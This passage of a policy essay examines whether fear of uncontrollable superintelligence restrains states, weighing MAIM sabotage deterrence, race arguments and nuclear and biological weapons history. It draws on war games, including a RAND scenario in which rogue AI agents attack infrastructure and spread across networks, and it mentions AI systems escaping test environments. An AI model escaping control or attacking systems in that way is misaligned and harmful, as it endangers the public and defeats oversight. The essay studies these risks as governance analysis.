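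Restraint would also need inspections, which can reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to inspect than AI in general, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres, and states could keep these separate from the computers that run their military AI. They accept that checking would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computing power. The American think tank NIPP is more sceptical of arms control for AI. It argues that AI is a general industrial technology that states can't count and limit by treaty as they can missiles, and that China benefits from slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up.

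Even if Katzke and Futerman are right, their argument applies only to a deliberate race for superintelligence. They say the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing for superintelligence, and in 2024 they considered this the dominant view in American politics. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* similarly recommends competing to spread AI through the economy instead of racing to build AGI. A government could follow that advice, never decide to build superintelligence, and still have companies whose models became more dangerous every year.

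### A lead as time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treats the difficulty of controlling superintelligence as a reason to race. In essays from 2024, he argued that the United States should get well ahead of China because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country that was a year ahead could spend several months making its systems safe and still finish first. It could then use its strength to negotiate international safety rules. The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports the first part of this plan.

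Rendall and colleagues doubt the rest of the plan. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not attack before the United States had built superintelligence, and that the United States could then impose its terms on China or disarm it with acceptable losses. He also assumes that American leaders would use their lead for safety. But the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that it cares whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

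The lead may also be too short. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics answered in AI Frontiers, put the United States only months ahead of China in 2025. The United States could then spend only months on safety before China caught up, and theft of the model weights could eliminate even that time. A longer lead would allow more time for safety, but by Katzke and Futerman's reasoning it would also give China more reason to attack.

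If Aschenbrenner is right, fear of losing control of AI can be a reason to build it. A government that expects someone to build superintelligence may believe that it would take more care than its rival, and its rival may believe the same. Rendall and colleagues point out that even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may decide the outcome. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them led by people who dismissed safety concerns.

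### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In 2025 three Americans proposed that states should deter one another from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the reasoning, which has six steps:

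1. A state starts a project that could produce superintelligence.
2. If it keeps control of the system, it may be able to dominate its rivals.
3. If it loses control, the system threatens every country, including those rivals.
4. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project whichever outcome it expects.
5. The rival threatens to interfere, and does so if the project continues.
6. A state that expects this does not start, or it goes slowly and lets others see what it is doing.

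Interference could begin with covert disruption of a model's training, then escalate to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. As a last resort, it could extend to targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder measures would give the other side chances to stop.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine in which each side expects devastating retaliation if it attacks. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's AI project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, answering critics in AI Frontiers in September 2025, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat can work even if the victim would never learn who was responsible, because the prospect of losing the project deters it.

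MAIM gives a state another reason to fear the consequences of its own model. Leaders who are sure that they can control superintelligence may still hold back if they expect an attack. Unlike the exposure argument, MAIM doesn't require them to fear the system themselves, but they do have to believe that a rival fears it enough to attack.

Delaney, writing for IAPS, estimates the chance of this happening, with China as the state that interferes. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI development by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%. They are one researcher's guesses, but they show that a plan can probably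 fail even if each step is likely to succeed. Delaney also thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably agree to limit its own AI, which would make it easier for the United States to back down.

### Would the threat work?

David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. A state must draw a red line that its rival would have to cross to reach its goal. The state must be able to explain the line and see when the rival crosses it, and it needs both the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must base its decisions on such harms and gains. Abecassis thinks that MAIM fails several of these conditions and that its main problem is the lack of a clear red line.

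Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the red line. They argue that other states would be justified in stepping in if a large group of AI systems were designing their successors without human help. Abecassis objects that this is dangerously late, because a state might move quickly from automated research to a weapon that could disable its rival's nuclear forces. It might also be unclear when a state had crossed the line, because AI systems already help with AI research and their share of the work can grow gradually, without any single step that would justify an attack. Drawing the line earlier, at models that could automate research, is also difficult because leading models improve broadly. A model that a company trains for ordinary programming may also be better at AI research. Katzke and Futerman face the same difficulty, since they hope that inspectors could tell a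 superintelligence project from civilian work.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. They also deny that a red line must be exact. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. However, a grid failure would be obvious, while two governments could argue for months about whether a laboratory had automated its research. Vague threats therefore seem more useful against sudden attacks than against gradual progress. Abecassis would prefer much earlier red lines, around the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Other states could monitor these activities more easily, but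 such early limits would also delay some of AI's benefits.

Sabotage is also harder to time when states can't see each other's progress clearly. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND warn that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early. Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that present methods will lead to superintelligence, so China could follow American progress closely and still be caught unprepared.

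Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race for superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM. They expect intelligence agencies to spy on foreign AI projects anyway, and they think security at most laboratories is lax enough for a capable state to learn a great deal. Inspections of data centres and checks on chip locations could later add to what spies find. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a policy, but it does not show that the threat of sabotage would restrain anyone. A government that thinks it can hide its progress has less reason to fear sabotage.

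Sabotage might also do too little damage. Abecassis points out that after an attack on a model's training, developers can go back to an earlier version. An attack on the equipment would have to reach different kinds of machines belonging to different organisations. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A state could also move its work into fortified underground sites or spread it among many places. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Protecting them would take time and effort that a state in a race could hardly spare. That seems a good answer as long as training needs such buildings, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let developers use widely available hardware in the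 long run.

Rehman and his colleagues argue that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it. If an attack would do no other harm, the state has little to lose by carrying on, and it might succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats are still useful if they push a state towards less dangerous methods, make it spend money on protection and reveal its intentions. But a state that expects either to rule the world or to be ruled may not be put off by the risk of a delay. To stop it, its rivals would probably have to threaten something it values more than the project. Abecassis describes this as a move from denial, which makes an action fail, to punishment, which harms the state even if the action succeeds. He thinks punishment is more likely to escalate.

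A threat of punishment is harder to believe when both sides have nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars. Data centres support a country's economy and armed forces, so the United States might see an attack on them as much more serious than China intended. China might also decide that it could copy American advances fast enough to make an attack unnecessary.

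*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines when a state might be tempted to attack. The newsletter Import AI interprets the paper as showing that belief in powerful AI makes war more likely, and sees a dilemma about how much to tell policymakers. Warnings that make a government more careful with its own models could also make it more willing to attack someone else's.

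Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates the danger of escalation, and that MAIM would reduce that danger by giving states a graded set of responses and a reason to negotiate. They also reject the complaint by Rehman and his colleagues that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive", because they see a state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor. But they accept that a country such as Russia, with a weak AI industry, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

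In April 2025 Abecassis asked why states were not already going beyond export controls and using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Secret sabotage would be hard to detect, so its apparent absence is little evidence that it isn't happening. But a threat deters a government only if the government knows about it, so until a rival makes a clear threat, a government has little reason to let fear of sabotage stop its project.

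Some researchers at RAND would rather make losing the race less frightening. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience as a way to deter conflict without holding back American technology. In terms of the formal models, if a state could recover from coming second, the winner's advantage would be smaller and the state would have less reason to gamble.

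### Keeping models from terrorists

A terrorist group that obtained a dangerous model could attack the state that built it or that state's rival, so both states have reason to keep such models away from terrorists. The Center for AI Safety recommends that governments track advanced chips, stop chip smuggling, and guard model weights as closely as classified intelligence. It also wants developers to build in safeguards against misuse.

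These measures require less trust than restraint in a race does. A state that protects its own model weights is safer whatever its rival does, and keeps its technological advantage. But terrorists could still steal the rival's model, so each state has some interest in the other's security.

Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about loss of control. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has an incentive to share methods of preventing it. They note that the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Those locks are perhaps even more like measures against terrorists, since both keep weapons from people who have no authority to use them. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* also suggests that rivals will find it easier to agree as they recognise that they face the same risks.

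But a state doesn't want its rival's security to be too good. Measures that keep out terrorists also keep out its own spies, who may be trying to copy the rival's models or prepare to sabotage them. MAIM makes this conflict worse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to guard their weights closely, but not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that foreign governments can see what they are doing. A state could try to protect its weights from theft while leaving its data centres open to disruption. That would be difficult, because a weakness that lets in a foreign intelligence service might also let in a skilled criminal group.

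### When a rival has more to lose

The shared interest weakens if a state expects the harm to fall mostly on its rival. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a leak would do 1 unit of harm to the state and 4 to its rival, and that the state counts each unit of harm to its rival as a quarter of a unit of gain for itself. The gain then cancels the loss, so the state has no reason to pay for better security, even though a leak would put it in real danger.

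A state can expect such uneven harm from a cyberattack more easily than from a contagious disease. It might even use the attackers against its rival, and they would then no longer be a common enemy of the two states. Delaney's list of ways China could disrupt American AI includes secretly hiring American criminals.

Countries can also be unevenly exposed because some are better prepared. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries good at managing risk and recovering from disruption could overtake those that reached advanced AI first. Jackson offers this as a reason to prepare, but it also means that an attack that harms every country can leave one of them stronger relative to the others. A government that cares mainly about its relative position might therefore tolerate some disorder.

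A government that leaked a dangerous model to sabotage a rival would be taking a large risk, because it could not control who copied the model next, and a victim that traced the model to its source might retaliate. This strategy seems to make no sense for the worst catastrophes. If a leaked model could help start a pandemic or could escape human control, hardly any government could expect to be safe. Governments' shared interest in security is therefore strongest in those cases, and weakest for crimes and disruptions that a well-defended country could survive.

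### Government projects, companies and foreign models

Katzke and Futerman's argument bears most directly on whether a state builds superintelligence itself. It applies to private companies only if officials see their work as part of the same race. Abecassis suggests that even then, governments may let companies press ahead because they fear any intervention would spoil their chance of winning.

MAIM is mainly about whether a state tolerates a foreign project. But a rival that feared an American data centre would have the same reason to attack it whether a company or the government owned it. A credible threat would therefore give the American government a reason to restrain its companies, and Delaney expects the government to take a more active role if China starts to interfere. Officials who had ignored warnings about a company's model might pay attention once the model had made the country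 a target.

Fear of terrorists has little effect on whether a state builds a model. It mainly affects which models the state allows its companies to release and how well it makes them guard the rest. It also gives a state reason to object when another country publishes a dangerous model, but much less reason to object when that country keeps such a model well guarded.

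## What states did with biological and nuclear weapons

No government has had to decide whether to build superintelligence, but several have decided whether to build weapons that could kill their own people. Those decisions allow a rough test of the exposure argument, because they show whether states did without weapons that endangered them. The test is rough because the cases are few and nobody can rerun the Cold War with different leaders. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and notes that some of them also warn of these limits.

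### The American renunciation of biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which it had been developing since the Second World War. No treaty required this. Nixon said that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. That is very close to the exposure argument, and he acted on it without waiting for the Soviet Union to give up its own biological weapons.

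Nixon had other reasons too. Soon after taking office, he had ordered a full review of the subject, the first in over 15 years according to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). Officials doubted that commanders could rely on weapons whose effects were slow and hard to predict. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that if anyone used germs against Americans, he would respond with nuclear weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, argued that germ weapons might be cheap to copy, so by developing them the United States would help poorer countries acquire something that could threaten American cities.

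The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) told officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to refer to the two separately. Nixon kept chemical weapons for retaliation. Unlike biological weapons, they can't start an epidemic, so they were less dangerous to their owner, but the armed forces also found them more useful than biological weapons. Either difference could explain why he kept them.

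Nixon's decision therefore supports a modest version of the argument, that a government may give up a weapon that frightens it when the weapon adds little to the rest of its arsenal. Even then, some of the people who work for a president may disobey his order. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that CIA staff had kept a small stock of toxins in defiance of Nixon's order.

### The Soviet biological programme

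The Soviet Union faced much the same danger and made the opposite choice. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, in which states promised not to develop or keep such weapons. The convention did not provide for inspections. Over the next few years Soviet leaders secretly expanded their programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and included work on contagious diseases such as smallpox and plague.

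Soviet officials may already have had a warning that their biological weapons could kill people at home. In 1971 ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a town near the Aral Sea, and three of them died. The authorities stopped the outbreak with quarantine and mass vaccination. A former Soviet general later said that a weapons test on an island in the sea had caused it, though some specialists doubt his account.

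There is much less doubt about the 1979 leak in the city of Sverdlovsk, where anthrax escaped from a military laboratory and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security police took away hospital records. The government kept to this story until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time of the leak, admitted that the military was responsible. A team led by Meselson found that most of the victims had lived or worked downwind of the laboratory.

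Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so the disaster stayed local, but an escape of smallpox might have spread further. The programme still continued for more than a decade after the leak, and the government moved some of the work to a more remote site in Kazakhstan.

Defectors and historians give several reasons. Many Soviet officials assumed the Americans were lying about having stopped, and the convention included no way to check. Some scientists saw military money as a way to rebuild Soviet biology. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who left for the United States in 1992, wrote that planners intended to use contagious diseases against distant targets. They presumably expected distance and vaccination to protect the Soviet population.

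This case probably counts most strongly against the exposure argument. After 1979, Soviet leaders could hardly deny that their programme might kill Soviet citizens. But it had not killed any of the leaders, and they did not have to answer to voters or a free press, so a danger to the country was not necessarily a danger to them. A supporter could reply that nobody expects to have a vaccine against a superintelligence, so leaders would find it harder to believe they were safe. That seems right, though Soviet leaders trusted precautions that had already failed.

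### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

Nuclear tests harmed people even without a nuclear war. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Scientists later found that children's teeth contained radioactive material from nuclear tests. Governments could see that their tests were contaminating their own citizens' food.

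The nuclear powers first tried a voluntary moratorium on testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed within weeks. Fear of fallout persisted, but Soviet leaders had decided that the military and political value of testing mattered more.

In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. President John F. Kennedy defended the treaty partly by warning that fallout could give children cancer. He also hoped it would slow the spread of nuclear weapons and improve relations with Moscow. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and the two superpowers went on to carry out hundreds of them. They had failed to agree on how many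 inspections a complete ban would need, but each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from abroad.

Fear of self-harm led these governments to give up some nuclear tests, but only those that poisoned their own people. France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Both were still building up their arsenals and felt they had more to lose by stopping.

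*Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability* (2024) lists other partial limits, including bans on nuclear weapons in orbit, in Antarctica and on the seabed. Here too, states gave up fairly little, since these limits mostly kept weapons out of places where no state depended on them.

### The failure of international control

Governments once discussed giving up nuclear weapons altogether. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when powerful people took such ideas seriously. The physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Roosevelt and Churchill. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body should own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential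 security*).

Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have handed over its few bombs only once the new controls were working. No state could have used a Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come before inspections. It had already begun its own crash programme, and it tested its first bomb in 1949 with help from spies inside the American project.

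Hatz reports two explanations for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing mistrust, fears about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In 1946 only the United States had bombs, so the Soviet Union was exposed to American weapons and could reduce that danger by getting its own. The exposure argument hardly applies to a government in that position.

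The United States and the Soviet Union did better in 1968, when they signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. The treaty limited other countries much more than it limited the superpowers, because their shared fear gave them a reason to keep the bomb from others but not to give up their own.

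### Why the arsenals kept growing

American and Soviet leaders knew that a nuclear war would be ruinous. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*, a review of a history by David Holloway, quotes President Harry Truman's warning to Stalin in January 1953 that war could now bring only "ruin for your regime and your homeland". In 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that a new world war would end civilisation. His rivals attacked him for it, and within weeks he said instead that only capitalism would perish.

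In 1949 a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer advised President Truman against developing the hydrogen bomb, partly because there was no limit to the destruction it could cause. When Truman met his advisers in January 1950, he asked whether the Russians could build one. They said yes, and he decided to go ahead. His decision depended on what he expected his rival to do, as the formal models would predict.

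The United States had roughly 1,000 warheads when Truman left office and more than 30,000 by the mid-1960s. The world total passed 70,000 in 1986 and is now about 12,200, according to QOSHE's *The world is drifting towards a new nuclear arms race* (2026), an opinion column. So states eventually dismantled most of their warheads but kept enough to destroy one another.

A nuclear weapon endangers its owner mainly if a war starts, and governments believed that owning it made war less likely. Fear of nuclear war could therefore lead them to build more warheads, because a larger force was more likely to survive an attack and so to deter one. The review of Holloway's book mentions Daniel Ellsberg's image of a single "doomsday machine" that several leaders hold triggers to and none can make safe alone. A state that disarmed by itself would still have been threatened by other states' weapons.

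Still, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This gives some support to the idea behind the exposure argument, since leaders with nuclear weapons have been very reluctant to start a catastrophe that would reach them. But the argument is meant to explain whether states build a technology, and states did build nuclear weapons.

Even the remaining limits on nuclear weapons have weakened, and RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, describes arms control as "in a coma". New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Pugwash's *Scientists must step up to avert a nuclear breakout* (2026) points out that the two countries have no such limits for the first time in more than 50 years. The NPT's review conference later in 2026 ended without agreement, as the previous two had.

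### Accidents and safety measures

Some dangers came from a state's own weapons in peacetime. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. Further crashes scattered radioactive material in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. The United States responded by ending its routine flights with nuclear-armed bombers and making its weapons safer, but it did not consider giving them up. The Soviet government responded similarly to the Sverdlovsk accident, though less openly.

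The United States told the Soviet Union about its locks against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons because an accidental or rogue Soviet launch could have killed Americans. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) credits earlier contacts between experts with making this possible. It argues that a lack of such contacts held back similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though the circumstances otherwise favoured it.

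American officials also worried that better locks would make Pakistan's leaders feel safe enough to keep weapons closer to readiness, which could raise the overall danger. Pakistani officials worried that American devices might contain a hidden means of disabling their weapons. Hatz reports a finding by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding that helps explain the pattern: a government can pass on a simple safety idea in a conversation or a speech, but more complex technology requires specialists to work together, and each side then risks revealing secrets.

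Nuclear cooperation between the United States and China never became dependable. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China came late to nuclear science and safety and was eager to learn from the United States. The two countries' weapons laboratories stopped working together in the late 1990s after American accusations of spying. In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing, but NTI (2026), an American non-profit, says rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Both governments would suffer if terrorists stole nuclear material, but this shared interest has not kept official cooperation going.

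### The Soviet semi-automatic launch system

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system, often called the "dead hand", so that the country could still retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Leaders could activate the system in a crisis. If it then detected signs of a nuclear attack and lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a bunker could order a launch. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a precedent for automating such decisions.

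An error in this system could have destroyed the Soviet Union along with its enemies. Soviet planners built it anyway because they feared a surprise attack more. Their fear of an error still influenced the design, since they rejected a fully automatic version and kept people in charge of the final step. The system may also have made leaders less hasty, because they no longer had to launch at the first warning to be sure of retaliating.

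### South Africa and North Korea

Smaller states have made very different decisions about the bomb. Sweden and Switzerland both considered building one in the 1950s and 1960s and decided that the political, moral and security drawbacks were too great. Some Swedish opponents argued that a bomb would make the country a target in a war it might otherwise avoid. This is one of the few cases in which fear of provoking an attack seems to have helped dissuade a state from building a weapon, although American protection and pressure also mattered.

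South Africa went further. Its white minority government secretly built six nuclear bombs, which President F. W. de Klerk ordered destroyed in 1990. It is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and given them all up. It did so because Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Cold War was ending, and de Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation. The bombs were also no help against the main threat to the regime, which came from its own population. The danger of the weapons themselves had little to do with the decision. Some historians, however, think the government did not want a future black majority government to inherit them. That would be a kind of exposure, since officials would have feared what their successors might do with the weapons.

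North Korea's rulers, by contrast, concluded that they needed nuclear weapons to survive. They tested their first bomb in 2006 and have continued their weapons programme despite sanctions and poverty. North Korean officials point to Iraq and Libya, whose leaders were overthrown and killed after giving up their weapons programmes. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attacks the country's command system. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says North Korea has formalised its nuclear strategy and is expanding its arsenal. RSIS argues that the Israeli and American attacks on Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, have strengthened the belief that a state is not safe without them.

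Both governments considered what nuclear weapons would do for them. De Klerk's government was preparing to share power and had little use for them, while North Korea's expects to be overthrown without them. A ruler who thinks a dangerous technology keeps him alive will tolerate a lot of risk from it.

### Rendall's explanation

Matthew Rendall, who co-wrote the paper on racing to superintelligence, has also written about why states accepted the nuclear danger. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines how a technology that could destroy civilisation gets adopted and then becomes almost impossible to remove. "Macrosecuritisation" means persuading the world that a danger threatens everyone and justifies extraordinary measures. Rendall builds on the late Nathan Sears's work on why this so often fails.

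One reason is that when the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity, or whether it called for anything as drastic as international control. Rendall makes this point in *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, his summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. By the time the danger was obvious, the great powers already had large arsenals and military plans that relied on them.

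The other reason is that governments believed the bomb made wars less frequent, and each year without a nuclear war seemed to confirm this. Rendall thinks relying on the bomb will end in catastrophe in the long run. Rendall and colleagues say deterrence is statistically almost certain to fail eventually, and they fear that early success in controlling AI would make people similarly complacent.

Both beliefs can be reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. A president then faces a risk of about 4% over a four-year term, which may seem acceptable if nuclear weapons prevent ordinary wars. Over a century the risk is 63%, and over five centuries more than 99%. No single leader has to accept the risk over centuries, and most of the people who would suffer have not been born.

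The long-run result depends on the yearly risk staying high. If the yearly risk started at 1% and halved every decade, the total risk would never exceed about 18%. Rendall's conclusion is therefore strongest if states do nothing to make their arsenals safer. States have used locks and treaties to do so, although several of those treaties are no longer in force.

Rendall says only that the pattern "possibly" applies to AI. But AI models are already useful, and each year without a disaster will make their benefits look more certain and the warnings exaggerated. A government that waits for proof of the danger may by then depend too much on AI to give it up.

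### How far AI resembles these weapons

The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that an AI system may act without an order, which favours the exposure argument. A government can own thousands of warheads and expect never to use them, because a warhead does nothing until someone gives an order. If loss of control is a real possibility, the danger from AI begins when developers train and run the system, and a state can't get the benefits while keeping the system locked away. The fear that stopped leaders from using nuclear weapons, but not from building them, might therefore stop them from building a superintelligence.

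Biological weapons are a closer comparison to AI models than nuclear weapons are, because a pathogen can also escape from its makers and multiply. But their history is less encouraging, because the Soviet Union built more of them even after the United States, which faced the same danger, gave its own up.

AI's civilian value weakens the argument. Nixon could end work on biological weapons and keep research on vaccines, and the public lost nothing from the test ban. A government that gave up its most capable AI models might lose medical research, economic growth and tax revenue as well as military power. The same model may do both useful and dangerous work, so giving up only the dangerous work would be harder.

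Private ownership also makes restraint harder. Nixon could close a government programme with a memorandum, but a president can't stop an AI company so easily. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes companies and governments as caught up in the same competition. One advantage is that a company has to show its products to customers, so it can't hide them as completely as the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat's work, although it can keep its newest models to itself for months.

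People also dispute whether advanced AI is dangerous at all. Several of the works in Hatz's review contrast this with the unified response to the destruction of Hiroshima. Rendall's account of early disagreement about the bomb seems to contradict them, but both can be right. In 1945 it was much less clear that nuclear weapons might one day destroy civilisation than that one bomb could destroy a city. With AI, people dispute even whether it could cause destruction on the scale of a city, which weakens the exposure argument considerably.

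Checking whether a rival is complying may also be harder with AI. States kept to the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests partly because they could detect violations from a distance. The Soviet Union was able to cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention because nobody inspected its laboratories. AI could resemble either case. Hatz cites Baker, who thinks states could make the problem manageable by monitoring chips. Hatz also cites Sastry and colleagues, who note that chips give off no detectable radiation and that releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear equivalent. Once the weights are public, controls on chips are much less effective.

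Cooperation on safety might also be harder for AI than the story of the nuclear locks suggests. RAND's commentators warn that many methods for making AI safer also make it more useful. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can teach it to follow whatever values its owner prefers, and a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could help a developer train one that does. They suggest the United States and China start with less sensitive subjects, such as how to report accidents and manage risk. That would fit the record with Moscow, where simple ideas were easier to share than complex technology.

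Timing may matter as much as any of these differences. Governments had nine years between the 1954 fallout accident and the test ban to see the harm, argue about it and negotiate. AI systems that break rules or escape their test environments could provide similar warnings while the damage is still small. But if capabilities improve as quickly as some researchers expect, governments may have much less time to respond, and the first accident that convinces them to act could be too large to survive.

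## What war games and opinion surveys show

The history of nuclear and biological weapons shows how governments treated dangers they already understood. To learn how officials might treat a dangerous AI model, researchers have asked people to play those officials in invented crises. These games show which beliefs lead players to hold back or to race, though they can't predict what a president would do.

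### Intelligence Rising

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a board game that a group of academics has been developing since 2019. Players use cards and dice and act as government leaders and company executives. Each game has at least four competitors, such as the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent, in conditions that resemble a race to advanced AI.

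The designers have published the lessons that facilitators drew from 43 games over four years. They report that races were destabilising and that a sudden crisis could change the direction of AI development. International agreements often emerged but were hard to sustain. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

One game with five players shows why agreements were fragile. The two players who ran the United States led an effort to cooperate on safety research and to stop advanced AI development through an international agreement. China's player, who had played before, put large resources into secret moves from the beginning and gained a powerful advantage in cyber operations. As in any trust dilemma, the Americans were in effect offering restraint to a rival whose actions they could not see.

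The 43 games are poor evidence of how often a real race would end in disaster, because the designers decide how dangerous the technology is and dice rolls determine the rest. The designers also want the game to make players more aware of catastrophic risks, so they did not intend it as a neutral test. The players' dealings with each other are more informative. They repeatedly tried to negotiate but kept finding reasons to doubt the result.

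### RAND's crisis games

RAND runs a series of shorter exercises called "Day After AGI". Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, usually playing the president's senior national security advisers, and respond to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Halfway through, the crisis changes. By October 2025 RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Girven, who works on the project.

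Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to the exposure argument. Players learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says its own system has reached AGI and asks the government for support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs.

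The players disagreed about which danger was worse. Those who played down threats to humanity wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. They had all heard much the same briefing, so the difference presumably came from what they already believed, which matches the formal models.

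Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Predd and colleagues report that players also had to judge whether the technical claims were true. The players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. At present, the government might have to rely on a company's claims about this.

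Another scenario, Robot Insurgency, begins after the accident. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer networks worldwide and taking over factories. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the game, which began in spring 2025.

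The players' response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. They thought doing both would be very hard. A visible accident can therefore push rivals to cooperate, but only after they recognise it as an accident, and a real government might spend the week before that preparing for war.

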